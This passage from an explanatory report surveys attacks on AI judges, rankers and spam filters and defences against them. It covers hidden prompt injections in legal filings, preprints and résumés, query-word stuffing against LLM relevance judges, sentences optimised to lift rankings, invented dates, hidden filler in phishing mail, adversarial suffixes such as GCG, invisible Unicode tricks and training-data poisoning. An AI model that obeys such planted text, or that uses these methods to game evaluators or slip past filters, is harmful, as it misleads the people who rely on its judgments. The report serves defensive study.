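The Connecticut attempt could not have worked, because the state's courts don't use AI to review filings. When 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, the decision went against the plaintiff. ChatGPT's response to a question about hidden instructions was that it had noticed and ignored them. The decision is better evidence that the instructions failed than this explanation is, since a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong.

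The preprint authors probably gained little either. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) hid five of the texts found in preprints in two rejected papers and had GPT-4o review them, using four review requests ten times each. The texts had no measurable effect on the scores. In an earlier trial with one of the texts, GPT-4o gave the unaltered papers average ratings of 8.3 and 8.0 out of 10, so the scores had little room to rise. Stronger texts that the researchers wrote themselves, which imitated the special markers of a chat prompt, did raise the scores.

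Keuper's two plain sentences worked far better than the texts from the preprints, and differences in the set-ups may explain this. Keuper's review instructions stressed that the conference accepts fewer than 25% of papers, so GPT-5 mini's ratings had room to rise. Some of the texts from the preprints also forbade any mention of weaknesses, although the reviewers' requests asked for them. The models differed too, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some AI reviewers are highly vulnerable and others considerably more resistant.

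Zhang and colleagues had no data on which applicants employers chose, so nobody knows whether the hidden text in those résumés helped. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. A model ranked ten invented résumés for an IT support job. When the résumés were equally good and one contained an instruction to rate its author above all others, that résumé moved up in 85% of rounds with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 60% with GPT-4o mini. Moving up by a single place counted as a success, so these rates aren't comparable with those of Qian and colleagues.

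An evaluative sentence with no instruction worked as well as the instruction with DeepSeek-V3.2, but it moved the résumé up in only 7% of rounds with GPT-4o mini. When half the applicants had ten years of experience and half had five, the instruction raised an applicant with five years by an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2.

The benefit shrank as more applicants injected text into their résumés. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it almost vanished once about 80% of equally good résumés contained the injected text, because those applicants were competing for the same places. Hidden text on 1% of résumés is far below that level, and so are 20 hostile items among the digest's 2,000.

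*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest demonstration outside a laboratory. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning caught reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. They hid an instruction in every submitted PDF for a model to include two phrases in its review. The phrases were drawn at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was unlikely to use both by chance.

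In tests before the deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The method caught 795 reviews (about 1% of the total) by 506 people, even though the trick was publicly known for almost the whole review period. The number of reviewers who used a model undetected is unknown, so these figures don't give a success rate in actual use. The organisers also asked for two harmless extra phrases, which don't conflict with a request for a review, so such an instruction is probably easier to follow than a demand for undeserved praise.

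## Text that imitates relevance

Some hostile items get high scores without giving the model any instructions. A scoring model can't measure relevance directly, so it relies on proxies, features that usually accompany relevance, such as words shared with the query, a matching topic, a recent date or a confident tone. An author can include these features in text that doesn't give readers what they want, as in the boiler advertisement rewritten as a homeowner's diary.

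### Words copied from the query

Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) found this problem while testing whether language models could replace human relevance assessors, in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*. They asked nine models to grade 4,222 passages on a scale of 0 to 3, using passages from the 2021 and 2022 rounds of TREC. Human assessors had judged 33% of the passages relevant, meaning a grade of 2 or 3. With a basic prompt that only described the scale, GPT-4 judged 53% relevant and Cohere's Command-R+ judged 84% relevant. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly judged relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected.

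To test whether the query's words caused the mistakes, the researchers made a nonsense passage for each of 53 queries. They drew 100 words at random from a collection of American English texts and inserted the query at a random position. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages the top grade, "perfectly relevant". It made fewer such errors when the researchers scattered the query's words through the passage, or when they used a longer prompt to request an explanation or a judgment of how useful the passage would be in a report.

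The researchers also inserted queries into real passages that both the model and the human assessors had judged irrelevant. GPT-4 raised its grade for these more often than for the nonsense, but usually only to 1, the grade for a passage that seems related but doesn't answer the query. A grade of 1 is equivalent to 33 out of 100, far below the digest's cut-off of 70. Copying the query into a boiler advertisement would therefore raise its score but seldom get it into the digest.

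Adding a sentence that claimed the passage contained the exact answer had less effect than adding the query's words, and most of the larger models still gave every nonsense passage a 0. But that claim was much milder than the injected instructions that took over comparisons in more than 80% of cases, so the result doesn't show that copying the query's words is a stronger attack than injecting instructions.

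Ordinary accuracy tests are a poor guide to how well a model handles passages stuffed with query words. Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, agreement with the human assessors had a correlation of −0.68 with the average error on these passages. Models that agreed more with people usually made smaller errors, but agreement accounts for less than half of the variation. The basic prompt produced good agreement but much larger errors on these passages than the longer prompts did.

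All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o already resisted the nonsense passages well. Alaofi and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which matching words swayed human assessors.

### Why a filter for instructions lets imitation through

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that puts a second language model, the guard model, in front of the first. The guard model checks each text for an injected prompt and copies out any it finds. The software then searches the original text for the same words in the same order, allowing any characters between them because models often change spaces and punctuation when they copy. It deletes the match and passes the rest to the first model.

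The filter works well against commands. Shi and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 629 attacks on AI agents that handle tasks such as payments and messages. Without a filter, 54.5% of the attacks succeeded with at least one of four wordings. With GPT-4.1 as the guard model, none succeeded, and the guard model wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean texts.

A very small guard model is too unreliable to use. Qwen3 0.6B flagged 63% of clean texts when it answered directly and missed 76% of contaminated ones when it reasoned first. The 8-billion-parameter version missed 16% with reasoning, and the 32-billion version made almost no errors.

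The guard model recognises an injected prompt because the text is worded as a command or sets a task that conflicts with the user's. When the task is to judge relevance to heat pumps, a sentence about their running costs neither gives a command nor sets a conflicting task. What the filter catches also depends on its own prompt. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of injected prompts before Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection, and 16% afterwards. An operator could widen the definition to include words copied from the query, but the homeowner's honest post also contains "heat pump", and deleting those words would remove evidence that the post is relevant.

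Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, tried the filter on this kind of text. They used passages from the 2022 round of TREC and two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, both larger than the small models a digest would use. They inserted four kinds of text:

- the query itself
- an instruction to the model
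- a query variant, which is a rewording of the query
- a distracting passage, which reads naturally but which the researchers had checked by hand to be irrelevant

Each kind came in Arabic, English, Hebrew, Irish, Russian, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. The false-positive rate measures how often a model rated a passage higher than the human assessors did.

Vo and colleagues report two sets of baseline false-positive rates for untouched passages. The rates are 19% for GPT-OSS and 23% for Qwen3 in their text, but 22% and 26% in their results table. The table below uses the second pair because it appears beside the rates for altered passages. The other figures are averages over the eight languages, with the lowest and highest single-language figures in brackets.

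| Inserted text | GPT-OSS, no filter | GPT-OSS, filtered | Qwen3, no filter | Qwen3, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | Not reported | 26% | Not reported |
| Query | 28% (25–31%) | 20% (19–21%) | 34% (30–38%) | 29% (28–30%) |
| Instruction | 31% (18–69%) | 20% (19–25%) | 48% (31–62%) | 29% (28–30%) |
| Query variant | Not reported | 20% (19–23%) | Not reported | 28% (27–32%) |
| Distracting passage | Not reported | 21% (18–24%) | Not reported | 32% (28–35%) |

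Without the filter, inserting the query raised the false-positive rate in every language, by an average of 6 percentage points for GPT-OSS and 8 for Qwen3. Inserting instructions raised it more on average, but much less consistently across languages. An English instruction raised GPT-OSS's rate to 69%, whereas a Swahili one left it at 18%, below the baseline.

The filtered figures are harder to interpret. Vo and colleagues report that the guard model generally didn't treat query words as an injection, so it failed to remove them. In the table, though, the filtered rates for queries are about the same as those for instructions. These figures may come from a modified filter that the researchers told to look for inserted queries, which removed nearly all of them. They don't say which version they used for the table.

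The best evidence that imitation gets past the filter is Qwen3's result with distracting passages, which averaged 32% and reached 35% in English. This evidence is incomplete because there is no unfiltered rate to compare it with and no filtered rate for untouched passages. The missing rate for untouched passages matters because the filter itself changes scores. Vo and colleagues found that the guard model sometimes deleted legitimate text when a passage contained no clear injection. In the tests with inserted queries, GPT-OSS rated 3–4% of passages too low without the filter and 4–7% with it.

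The conclusion also depends on the baseline. Vo and colleagues write that query variants match or exceed the baseline in all languages. This is true for the lower pair of baselines, but with the higher pair, GPT-OSS exceeds its baseline only in English.

### One sentence that lifts a whole document

Copying the query is crude, and a language model can write something better. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a single sentence that raises a document's rank when inserted into the otherwise unchanged text. The sentence must not contain or answer the query, but it must include at least five terms associated with the query, or close equivalents.

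The researchers first had Qwen3-32B write candidate sentences, using the query, the target document and the five highest-ranked documents. They inserted each sentence at different points in the document and had the MiniLM cross-encoder rank the result. If no version reached the top ten, Qwen3 rewrote the most successful sentences, up to five times. The researchers then fine-tuned two models, with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, on the biggest successes from 800 queries. Finally, they trained these models on pairs of sentences, one that had reached the top ten and one that had just missed it. For the better model, this last stage raised the share of documents that reached the top ten from 25.6% to 44.5%.

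That figure is for documents that had ranked between 51st and 100th out of 1,000. The researchers also tried the five documents at the very bottom of each list. The table shows how many reached the top ten on 200 queries, for MiniLM and four other rankers. Neither the queries nor the four other rankers were used in training.

| Ranker | Started at 51–100 | Started at 996–1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, cross-encoder | 44.5% | 22.2% |
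| DistilRoBERTa, cross-encoder | 43.1% | 23.5% |
| ELECTRA, cross-encoder | 43.1% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B | 27.6% | 4.6% |
| RankZephyr 7B, listwise language model | 19.0% | 5.6% |

The sentences worked almost as well on the other two cross-encoders as on MiniLM, so an attacker doesn't need to know which of the three an operator uses. For the middle group, they worked least well on the language model, but about one document in five still got into its top ten. MiniLM's rates were much higher on two other query sets, from TREC 2019 and 2020, at about 80% for the middle group and 54–57% for the bottom group.

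In the procedure Bigdeli and colleagues describe, the trained model writes several sentences, and the software tries each one at every position and keeps the version the ranker scores highest. This conflicts with their claim that the trained model needs no further access to the ranker. The 44.5% therefore comes from many tries per document. MiniLM is public, so an attacker can make those tries on a downloaded copy.

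In one example, the query asked how to fill out an income tax return, and a passage about the tax forms of church employees rose from 72nd to 4th place after the model added one sentence to it. Such sentences are hard to detect. The altered documents had about as many grammatical errors as the originals, and a term-based spam detector flagged them about as rarely.

*One Word is Enough* (2026) reports success rates of around 50% from adding a single word related to the query. The edited documents were still more than 97% similar to the originals. Documents in the middle of the ranking were the easiest to move. In the digest, these would be items somewhat below the cut-off, such as an advertisement that already mentions home heating.

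Running two models in sequence helps only partly. *SentAttack* (2026) describes sentences written to get past an embedding search. When a second model reranked the 100 documents the search returned, up to 13.5% of the altered ones still reached the reranked top ten.

None of these rankers checks whether a text is true. The method in *VerTox* (2026) generates fluent documents that contain false claims about the query's subject. In one of its examples, a genuine document scored 0.571 and the false one scored 0.695. Garbled text from an older, word-by-word attack scored 0.351, so the readable text was both more effective and less conspicuous.

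### Invented dates and a confident tone

A date can act as a proxy for relevance because newer information is often better. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding a date to a passage changes its ranking when the rest of the text stays the same. Seven models each ranked 100 passages per query. The researchers then added an invented publication date to the start of each passage, from 1926 for the one ranked first, 1927 for the second and so on to 2025 for the last. Each model then ranked the passages again.

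Afterwards the average date of the top ten was later for every model, by between 0.8 years for Qwen2.5 72B and 4.8 years for Llama 3 8B. These shifts are small compared with the 90 years that a complete reversal would have produced. Replacing the passage in tenth place with the one in 58th would be enough to cause a shift of 4.8 years. Individual passages moved much further, in one case by 95 places.

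This test probably overstates the effect of the dates. The top ten passages initially had the ten oldest dates, so any change in which passages were in the top ten, even a random one, made their average date newer. Fang and colleagues don't describe a run in which every passage had the same date, which would have shown how much the order changes when dates don't differ.

The second test is more informative. A model chose the more relevant of two passages that human assessors had given the same grade. The preferred passage was then dated 1980 and the other 2025, and the model chose again. Llama 3 8B changed its answer in 25% of pairs, Llama 3 70B in 21%, Qwen2.5 7B in 12% and Qwen2.5 72B in 9%. The larger model in each family changed its answer less often, but the small Qwen model did so less often than the large Llama one. This test also lacks a control with equal dates, so the added text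 itself may have caused some of the changes.

A reader of a news digest usually wants recent items, so it is reasonable for the model to use the date, but the item's author supplies that date. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies of the web in which most page updates were trivial, such as a corrected typo, yet such an edit can reset the "last updated" date. An old advertisement could likewise score higher if it carried today's date.

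There is less evidence on tone. *SCI-Defense* (2026) argues that rhetoric can sway language models used for ranking because they process the whole text, not only its keywords. It proposes a detector for passages written to persuade. In the résumé experiment described earlier, a sentence of praise alone worked as well as an instruction on DeepSeek-V3.2 but rarely affected GPT-4o mini, so an operator also has to test the particular model for sensitivity to tone.

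### Harmless text hidden in phishing emails

Spammers instead imitate harmless mail so that a filter lets their messages through. In May 2026 Bertiger and Wescott, in *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, described two such emails that their company, Sublime Security, had caught. One was a fake cloud-storage renewal notice containing the small print of a real Adidas newsletter, with the font size set to zero so that only software would read it. The other posed as a message about health insurance and contained a scene from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background.

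Bertiger and Wescott call this use of hidden text indirect prompt injection, although the text contains no instruction. The simplest version dilutes the suspicious words in a message to get past a filter that measures their share. If 5 of 50 visible words are suspicious, the share is 10%, and adding 450 hidden harmless words reduces it to 1%. A long, friendly story can also change a language model's judgment of what the email is for, even though the model doesn't calculate such a share.

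Hiding text in emails is older than its use against language models. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* reports a rise in the practice during monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025. It became very common in 2026. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails of this kind between April and mid-July, all with a retail theme such as expiring reward points. Barracuda attributes the growth partly to generative AI, which can write different filler for every email at almost no cost. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reports that by June, almost all the prompt injection Sublime saw in real use was meant to get a harmless verdict from AI security tools.

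Wescott told IT Brew that Sublime had not seen the trick succeed, though it might in some circumstances. Sublime's systems flagged the cloud-storage notice because of other signals, such as suspicious links, urgent language and a sender who had never written before. They also flagged the health insurance email, and Sublime's AI analyst identified the hidden story itself as an attempt to evade spam filters. Barracuda does not report how many of the million emails reached an inbox.

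Both companies sell email security, and both know mainly about the messages they caught. Wescott might never have heard of an email that fooled Sublime's filter, so the absence of known successes is weak evidence that there were none. The volume doesn't show success either, since filler takes so little effort to add that senders may include it on the chance that it helps.

### Where honest optimisation ends

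Authors have long adapted their writing to the people and machines that decide who sees it. A journalist who puts "heat pump" in a headline uses the same technique as a spammer who puts it in an advertisement. Search engine optimisation is an established trade, and its newer branch, generative engine optimisation, targets language models. Many of these methods help readers. For example, a clear title or a summary in the reader's own vocabulary makes a useful text easier to recognise.

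On this view, an operator who penalises optimisation punishes the wrong people, because honest authors make obvious edits while a company with something to sell can pay for edits that no detector catches. *GEO-Bench* (2026) compares "white-hat" edits with black-box and white-box attacks under one protocol and measures how detectable each is at a fixed false-positive rate. An operator who uses such a detector also has to choose a false-positive rate, which is the share of honest authors it is willing to flag wrongly.

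The opposing argument is that places are limited, so an edit that raises an item's score without making it more useful gives the reader nothing and may push out a better item whose author didn't optimise. This is true even when the author means well, because an irrelevant post takes up a place whether its author is a spammer or sincerely believes it deserves attention.

Three tests could help to draw the line, but each has exceptions:

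- **Can the reader see the text?** A hidden newsletter in a phishing email fails this test. The sentences by Bigdeli and colleagues pass it, and they are still manipulative. Some hidden text is honest, such as image descriptions for blind readers.
- **Is the text true?** An invented date fails. But an irrelevant advertisement can be accurate in every word.
- **Does the added text help to answer the query?** Bigdeli and colleagues' rule that the sentence must not answer the query makes the attack easy to classify. If the sentence did contain the answer, the document would deserve at least part of its higher rank.

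The third test comes closest to the definition of a caused mistake, which depends on the reader's own standard. It also gives a sensible result in mixed cases. Suppose the boiler company adds an accurate comparison of the running costs of a boiler and a heat pump. The item is still an advertisement, but a reader choosing between the two may well want it, while a reader who follows heat pump policy would not. Under this test, the edit is optimisation for the first reader and manipulation for the second.

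An operator should therefore mostly judge the finished item rather than the technique. False dates and hundreds of words of hidden filler are exceptions, because they don't benefit any reader and software can sometimes detect them without judging relevance. Operators can't easily penalize visible text the way X penalizes reply-fishing, because a relevance score is a single number with no separate term to remove, and they rarely know which sentences the author added for the model.

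## Text optimised against a trained classifier

Someone writing text to look relevant has to guess which features raise a model's score. If they can test drafts on the model, or on a copy of it, software can search for those features. Spammers learned to do this against the first statistical filters, and this section starts with those attacks because their arithmetic is the easiest to follow.

### Good words against early spam filters

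Early statistical spam filters gave each word a weight and added up the weights of the words in a message, much like the linear classifier described earlier but with words as inputs instead of an embedding. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues at the University of Washington modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer looks for the easiest change that gets a message through and the filter's designer tries to anticipate it.

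Suppose an email scores +3 and the filter blocks everything above 0. Words that occur mostly in legitimate mail have negative weights, and each one the spammer adds lowers the score by 0.4. After seven such words the score is 0.2 and the email is still blocked. The eighth lowers it to −0.2, so the email gets through with its sales pitch unchanged. On the scale from 0 to 1, the score has fallen from 0.95 to 0.45.

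Lowd and Meek tested this attack on two kinds of filter in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). Spammers who got no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. Spammers who could send test messages to the filter needed only 30 words to do the same.

Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) notes that adding random or common words to spam did not work against a naive Bayes filter, which weighs each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Everyday words occur about as often in both, so their weights are close to zero. An attacker needs "good words", which are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam.

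Finding good words takes few queries because the weights add up. The spammer only has to learn whether a message passed, not its score. In the example, the email with seven added words scores 0.2. The spammer can add one candidate word at a time to that email, so testing 1,000 candidates takes 1,000 messages, and every candidate that gets the email through has a weight below −0.2.

The spammer can find such a borderline email quickly. If a blocked email and a legitimate one differ in 100 words, the spammer swaps half of those words, checks the verdict, and keeps halving the range in which the verdict changes. Seven tests narrow the range to a single word. In another 2005 experiment, on filters with more than 250,000 features, an attacker limited to 1,000 English words did almost as well as one with a 23,000-word dictionary.

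Virus Bulletin also describes a countermeasure that treats a word as neutral if an attacker could guess that the recipient uses it. The classifier would ignore "meeting" but still give weight to a colleague's unusual surname. This would help a digest whose reader has obscure interests, but an advertiser can easily guess the vocabulary of a topic like heat pumps.

### Automated search against neural classifiers

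In a neural classifier, the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so no fixed list of good words works on every text. Attackers instead run a search for each text. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2025) uses three such searches, each of which adds a short string to the end of the text.

The strongest attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), is white-box. It starts with ten arbitrary tokens and computes a gradient, which estimates how replacing each token would change the model's error. It uses the gradient to pick the 256 most promising replacements for each position, tries 128 strings that each change one token of the current string, and keeps the best. Over ten rounds, it tests 1,280 strings.

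The second search, BEAST, needs the model's scores but not its internals. It builds a 25-token string one token at a time, keeping seven versions as it goes. At each step, a small, separate language model proposes seven next tokens for each version, and BEAST keeps the seven of the resulting 49 strings that push the classifier furthest towards the wrong label. Because a language model proposes the tokens, the strings are less conspicuous than GCG's, and a random sample of them got past a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable. The third search, a baseline, tries up to 1,280 strings of ten random tokens.

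Other attacks change existing words. They typically find the words that most affect the verdict, then misspell them or replace them with similar ones. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran twelve such attacks from two free toolkits, with a limit of 500 queries per text. The targets were BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all fine-tuned to judge sentiment or detect abuse. On texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly, 63% of attempts succeeded against BERT, 66% against RoBERTa and 61% against XLNet. At GPT-6 Luna's price, 500 queries of the size used in the digest would cost about five cents.

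The most effective of the twelve attacks misspells words and changed only about 20% of the words in a text. Several attacks failed on texts of more than 1,000 words, but the homeowner's 300-word post is well within the length they can handle.

Some of these successful attacks did not make the classifier wrong. In one example, the software replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in a film review, and the classifier's new label, "positive", was correct for the new text. Asthana and colleagues had five people judge each of 5,581 altered texts, and the original label still fitted 67.6% of them, with about 81% for abusive comments but only about half for sentiment. If two thirds of the successes are genuine, the attacks fooled the classifiers in a little over 40% of attempts. This matters less for an advertiser, because an advertisement with a few odd words is still an advertisement.

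### Characters that people don't notice

A computer stores each character as a number. The Latin letter "a" is 97 and a Cyrillic letter that looks identical is 1072. A word with the Cyrillic letter in it looks normal to a reader, but the model receives different tokens. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SpamDam*, tested these look-alikes on a spam filter for text messages, along with three kinds of special character:

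- Invisible characters take up no space on the screen.
- Reordering characters, which exist for mixing scripts such as English and Arabic, make text appear in a different order from the one in which the computer stores it.
- Deletion characters tell the screen to erase the character before them, so the model may receive letters that the reader never sees.

The attack targeted a fine-tuned BERT spam filter, using 250 spam messages in 14 languages. A search program chose where to insert characters in the messages. Deletion characters worked best, getting 6.8% of the messages past the filter with one insertion and 20% with up to five. Invisible characters had no effect, probably because BERT's standard preprocessing removes invisible and control characters, which restores the original text. Removing a deletion character still leaves the letter it was meant to erase.

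Deletion characters got some English and Spanish spam past the filter, but no Chinese or Indonesian spam. With up to five insertions, they succeeded on 15% of promotional messages and 3% of messages about fake account problems. The filter was too strict to be useful, which lowered all these rates. It was trained on few legitimate messages, and it labelled 71% of the legitimate messages in a balanced test as spam.

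Prompted language models seem less affected by such tricks. Salman and Basta altered 300 spam messages in nine ways, including misspelled keywords and look-alike or invisible characters. GPT-4 caught 98.7% of the originals and at least as many of the altered messages for every trick. Mistral 7B caught 94.9% of the originals and between 94.9% and 97% of the altered ones. The 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did worst, falling from 89.3% to 81.6% when the messages contained invisible characters.

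Many models caught more of the altered messages than of the originals, probably because strange spelling is a sign of spam. For example, Hummel and colleagues' DistilBERT filter gave one spam message a spam probability near 0, but replacing some letters with digits raised it to near 1. When the software cleaned up the spelling, the filter missed the message again. In the few examples they show, none of their fixed edits changed a verdict from spam to legitimate.

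Salman and Basta's figures overstate the models' robustness for two reasons. They altered only spam, so a model that labels most messages as spam seems robust, and Mistral 7B had wrongly flagged more than a third of legitimate messages. The 300 messages also seem unusually easy to classify. GPT-4 missed 14% of the 5,000 spam messages in the full test but only 1.3% of these 300, and that gap is too large for a random sample if the prompt was the same.

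### The same attack on classifiers of many sizes

Howe and colleagues tested whether larger classifiers are more resistant to hostile text. They fine-tuned ten sizes of Pythia, an open model family from 2023, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They gave each model a new last layer that returned a label instead of text, and used 20,000 training examples per task. The table gives the lowest accuracy on clean text for the smallest and largest models.

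| Task | Pythia 7.6M | Pythia 11.6B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam: is an email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| IMDB: is a film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| Helpful: which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| Harmless: which of the two is more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 71.0% |
| PasswordMatch: are two passwords the same? | 99.5% | 99.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
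| WordLength: which of two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the model gets wrong after the attack. If the texts it already got wrong stay wrong, then:

Accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. The attack cuts the smallest model's accuracy from 86% to nearly zero, while the largest model's accuracy falls from 95.5% to at least 76% (95.5% × 0.8). The gap between the two models widens from about nine points on clean text to more than 70 under attack.

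On spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter model than the 124-million-parameter one, although both had clean accuracy of at least 98%. On WordLength, size made no difference. The prompt for that task includes an instruction to ignore everything after the second word, which is where the attack put its string. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and Harmless, but not on spam and not clearly on Helpful.

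Rates for different tasks aren't comparable, because GCG ran for ten rounds on three of the tasks and two rounds on the others. The results on Helpful and Harmless are also weak evidence about a good classifier, because no model reached 75% on either, and a verdict close to chance is easy to flip.

More computing power steadily improved the attack, and there was no level of effort at which a model became safe. Howe and colleagues fitted the trend with lines that amount to this formula:

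Odds of success = c × (attacker's compute)^a

The constants c and a depend on the model and task. For illustration, if a were 0.5, an attack that succeeds 10% of the time would have odds of 1 to 9. If the attacker used 100 times as much compute, the odds would rise tenfold to 10 to 9, a success rate of 53%. A larger model takes more compute to attack because every test runs the whole model. The larger Pythia models also needed more rounds, while the number of rounds was similar for all sizes of Qwen2.5.

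### Training on attacked text

Adversarial training means attacking one's own classifier and adding the attacked texts, with their correct labels, to its training data. Howe and colleagues did this in rounds. In each round they used GCG against the current version of the model to attack 200 more texts, and added the attacked texts to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, at most 800 from the pool and the rest clean. They strengthened the attack over the rounds because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped working.

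On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power to reach the same level. They kept any initial lead but did not extend it.

Li and colleagues found a similar gain for character tricks. They added 1,125 altered messages to the training data of their BERT filter, and the success rate of deletion characters fell from 20% to 4.8%. They tested only the tricks the filter had trained on, however, and a spammer is free to use others. Howe and colleagues tested several kinds of change:

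| Training attack | Later attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | GCG with twice as many rounds | Protection carried over at every size |
| GCG | BEAST | Protection carried over at every size |
| Random tokens | GCG | Success against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%; larger models gained less |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string nine tenths of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
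| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string at the start | No size was reliably protected |

The last row is the most worrying for an operator. The models had trained on thousands of strings, all at the end of the text, and may have learned mainly to discount the end. The test with strings at the start used only one training run per model because it takes a lot of compute, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the failure appeared at every model size. A hostile author can put a string anywhere, so the operator's training examples should include strings in many positions.

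### Who wins if both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues also measured how much computing power an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has used a given amount on adversarial training. For every model size, when the defender doubled the computing power used for training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling their own. For example, if the attacker's computing power had to grow with the 0.8th power of the defender's (an invented figure), a defender who used ten times as much would make the attacker use about 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as much. The defender did even worse against a new kind of attack or a new attack position.

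This advantage is in how fast the compute needed grows, not in how much is needed. In one test on spam, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The attack figure is for a single email, so attacking ten emails takes as much compute as all of the adversarial training. Both amounts are small. For a model with a billion parameters, the attack on one email takes about 2 × 10^15 operations, which a data-centre chip can do in a few seconds.

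Larger models moved the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that for sufficiently large models with adversarial training, attacking could eventually take more compute than defending. This extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested, and an operator who has chosen a small model to save money would benefit least from the trend.

### Words found on one filter and used on another

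GCG needs access to the model's internals, which spammers rarely have. An easier approach is to find words that work against one's own filter and hope they also work on others. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained a support vector machine, an older kind of filter, on two email collections. They adjusted the word counts of spam emails until that filter let them through. From the words that changed most, they kept those that occur only in legitimate mail, 11 for the first collection and 23 for the second. They then added these words to spam and tested it on fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 filters that had not been used in the search. The table shows how much spam the filters missed.

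| Position of the added words | GPT-2, Enron emails | BERT, Enron emails | GPT-2, LingSpam | BERT, LingSpam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No words added | 1% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 33% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| After the second sentence | 25% | 17% | 33% | 22% |
| After the third sentence | 10% | 13% | 20% | 12% |
| End | 5% | 3% | 10% | 4% |

Turning the words into grammatical sentences gave similar results. The 100% is probably a result of truncation, because Tang and Li's software kept only the first 32 tokens of each email. Rare words often take several tokens each, so at the start they would have filled most or all of that space and left the filters little else to classify. Words at the end usually fell outside it. A filter that read whole emails might do much better. Tang and Li explain the pattern by the way language models use early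 text as context for what follows, but that can't be the whole explanation, because BERT reads in both directions.

Filters also fail on text that nobody has optimised against them. When Tang and Li trained BERT on the Enron emails and tested it on text messages, it labelled 80% of the legitimate messages as spam. Salman and Basta trained several filters on a collection from 2012 and tested them on spam from 2020 to 2023. A support vector machine caught 7% of the newer spam, a small neural network 29% and Mixtral, a much larger language model, 81%. Adding five recent examples to Mixtral's prompt raised its rate to 93%. Size probably isn't the only reason Mixtral did better, since it had also learned from a great deal of other text before its training on spam.

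### Attacks on the training data

Attackers can also bias a filter by planting false examples in the data used to retrain it. Li and colleagues collected their spam from screenshots that people post on social networks, where anyone can post a fake report. In one experiment, they added a well-known brand name to harmless messages and put them in the training data labelled as spam. With fake reports at 1%, the filter marked as spam 54% of new harmless messages that mentioned the brand, while its overall accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. Fake reports without a shared word did little harm in realistic numbers, lowering the share of spam caught by at most 1.6 points.

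If the digest learns from a "not relevant" button, a boiler company with enough accounts could use the same method against heat pump makers. Spammers can also do this kind of damage by accident. Virus Bulletin describes a filter that was trained on spam padded with ordinary words and became more likely to block legitimate mail.

### Is a larger model safer?

Size alone doesn't make a classifier reliably safer, and the studies measure different things. Howe and colleagues and Asthana and colleagues both count only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, but Howe and colleagues ran a new search of fixed strength for each text, while Asthana and colleagues stopped at 500 queries. Tang and Li count all missed spam, including spam the filter would have missed without the attack, and Salman and Basta report the share still caught. Salman and Basta also tried the same alterations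 on two sizes of Llama 2 and found little difference. Howe and colleagues tested far more sizes, so their mixed results are the best guide to optimised strings.

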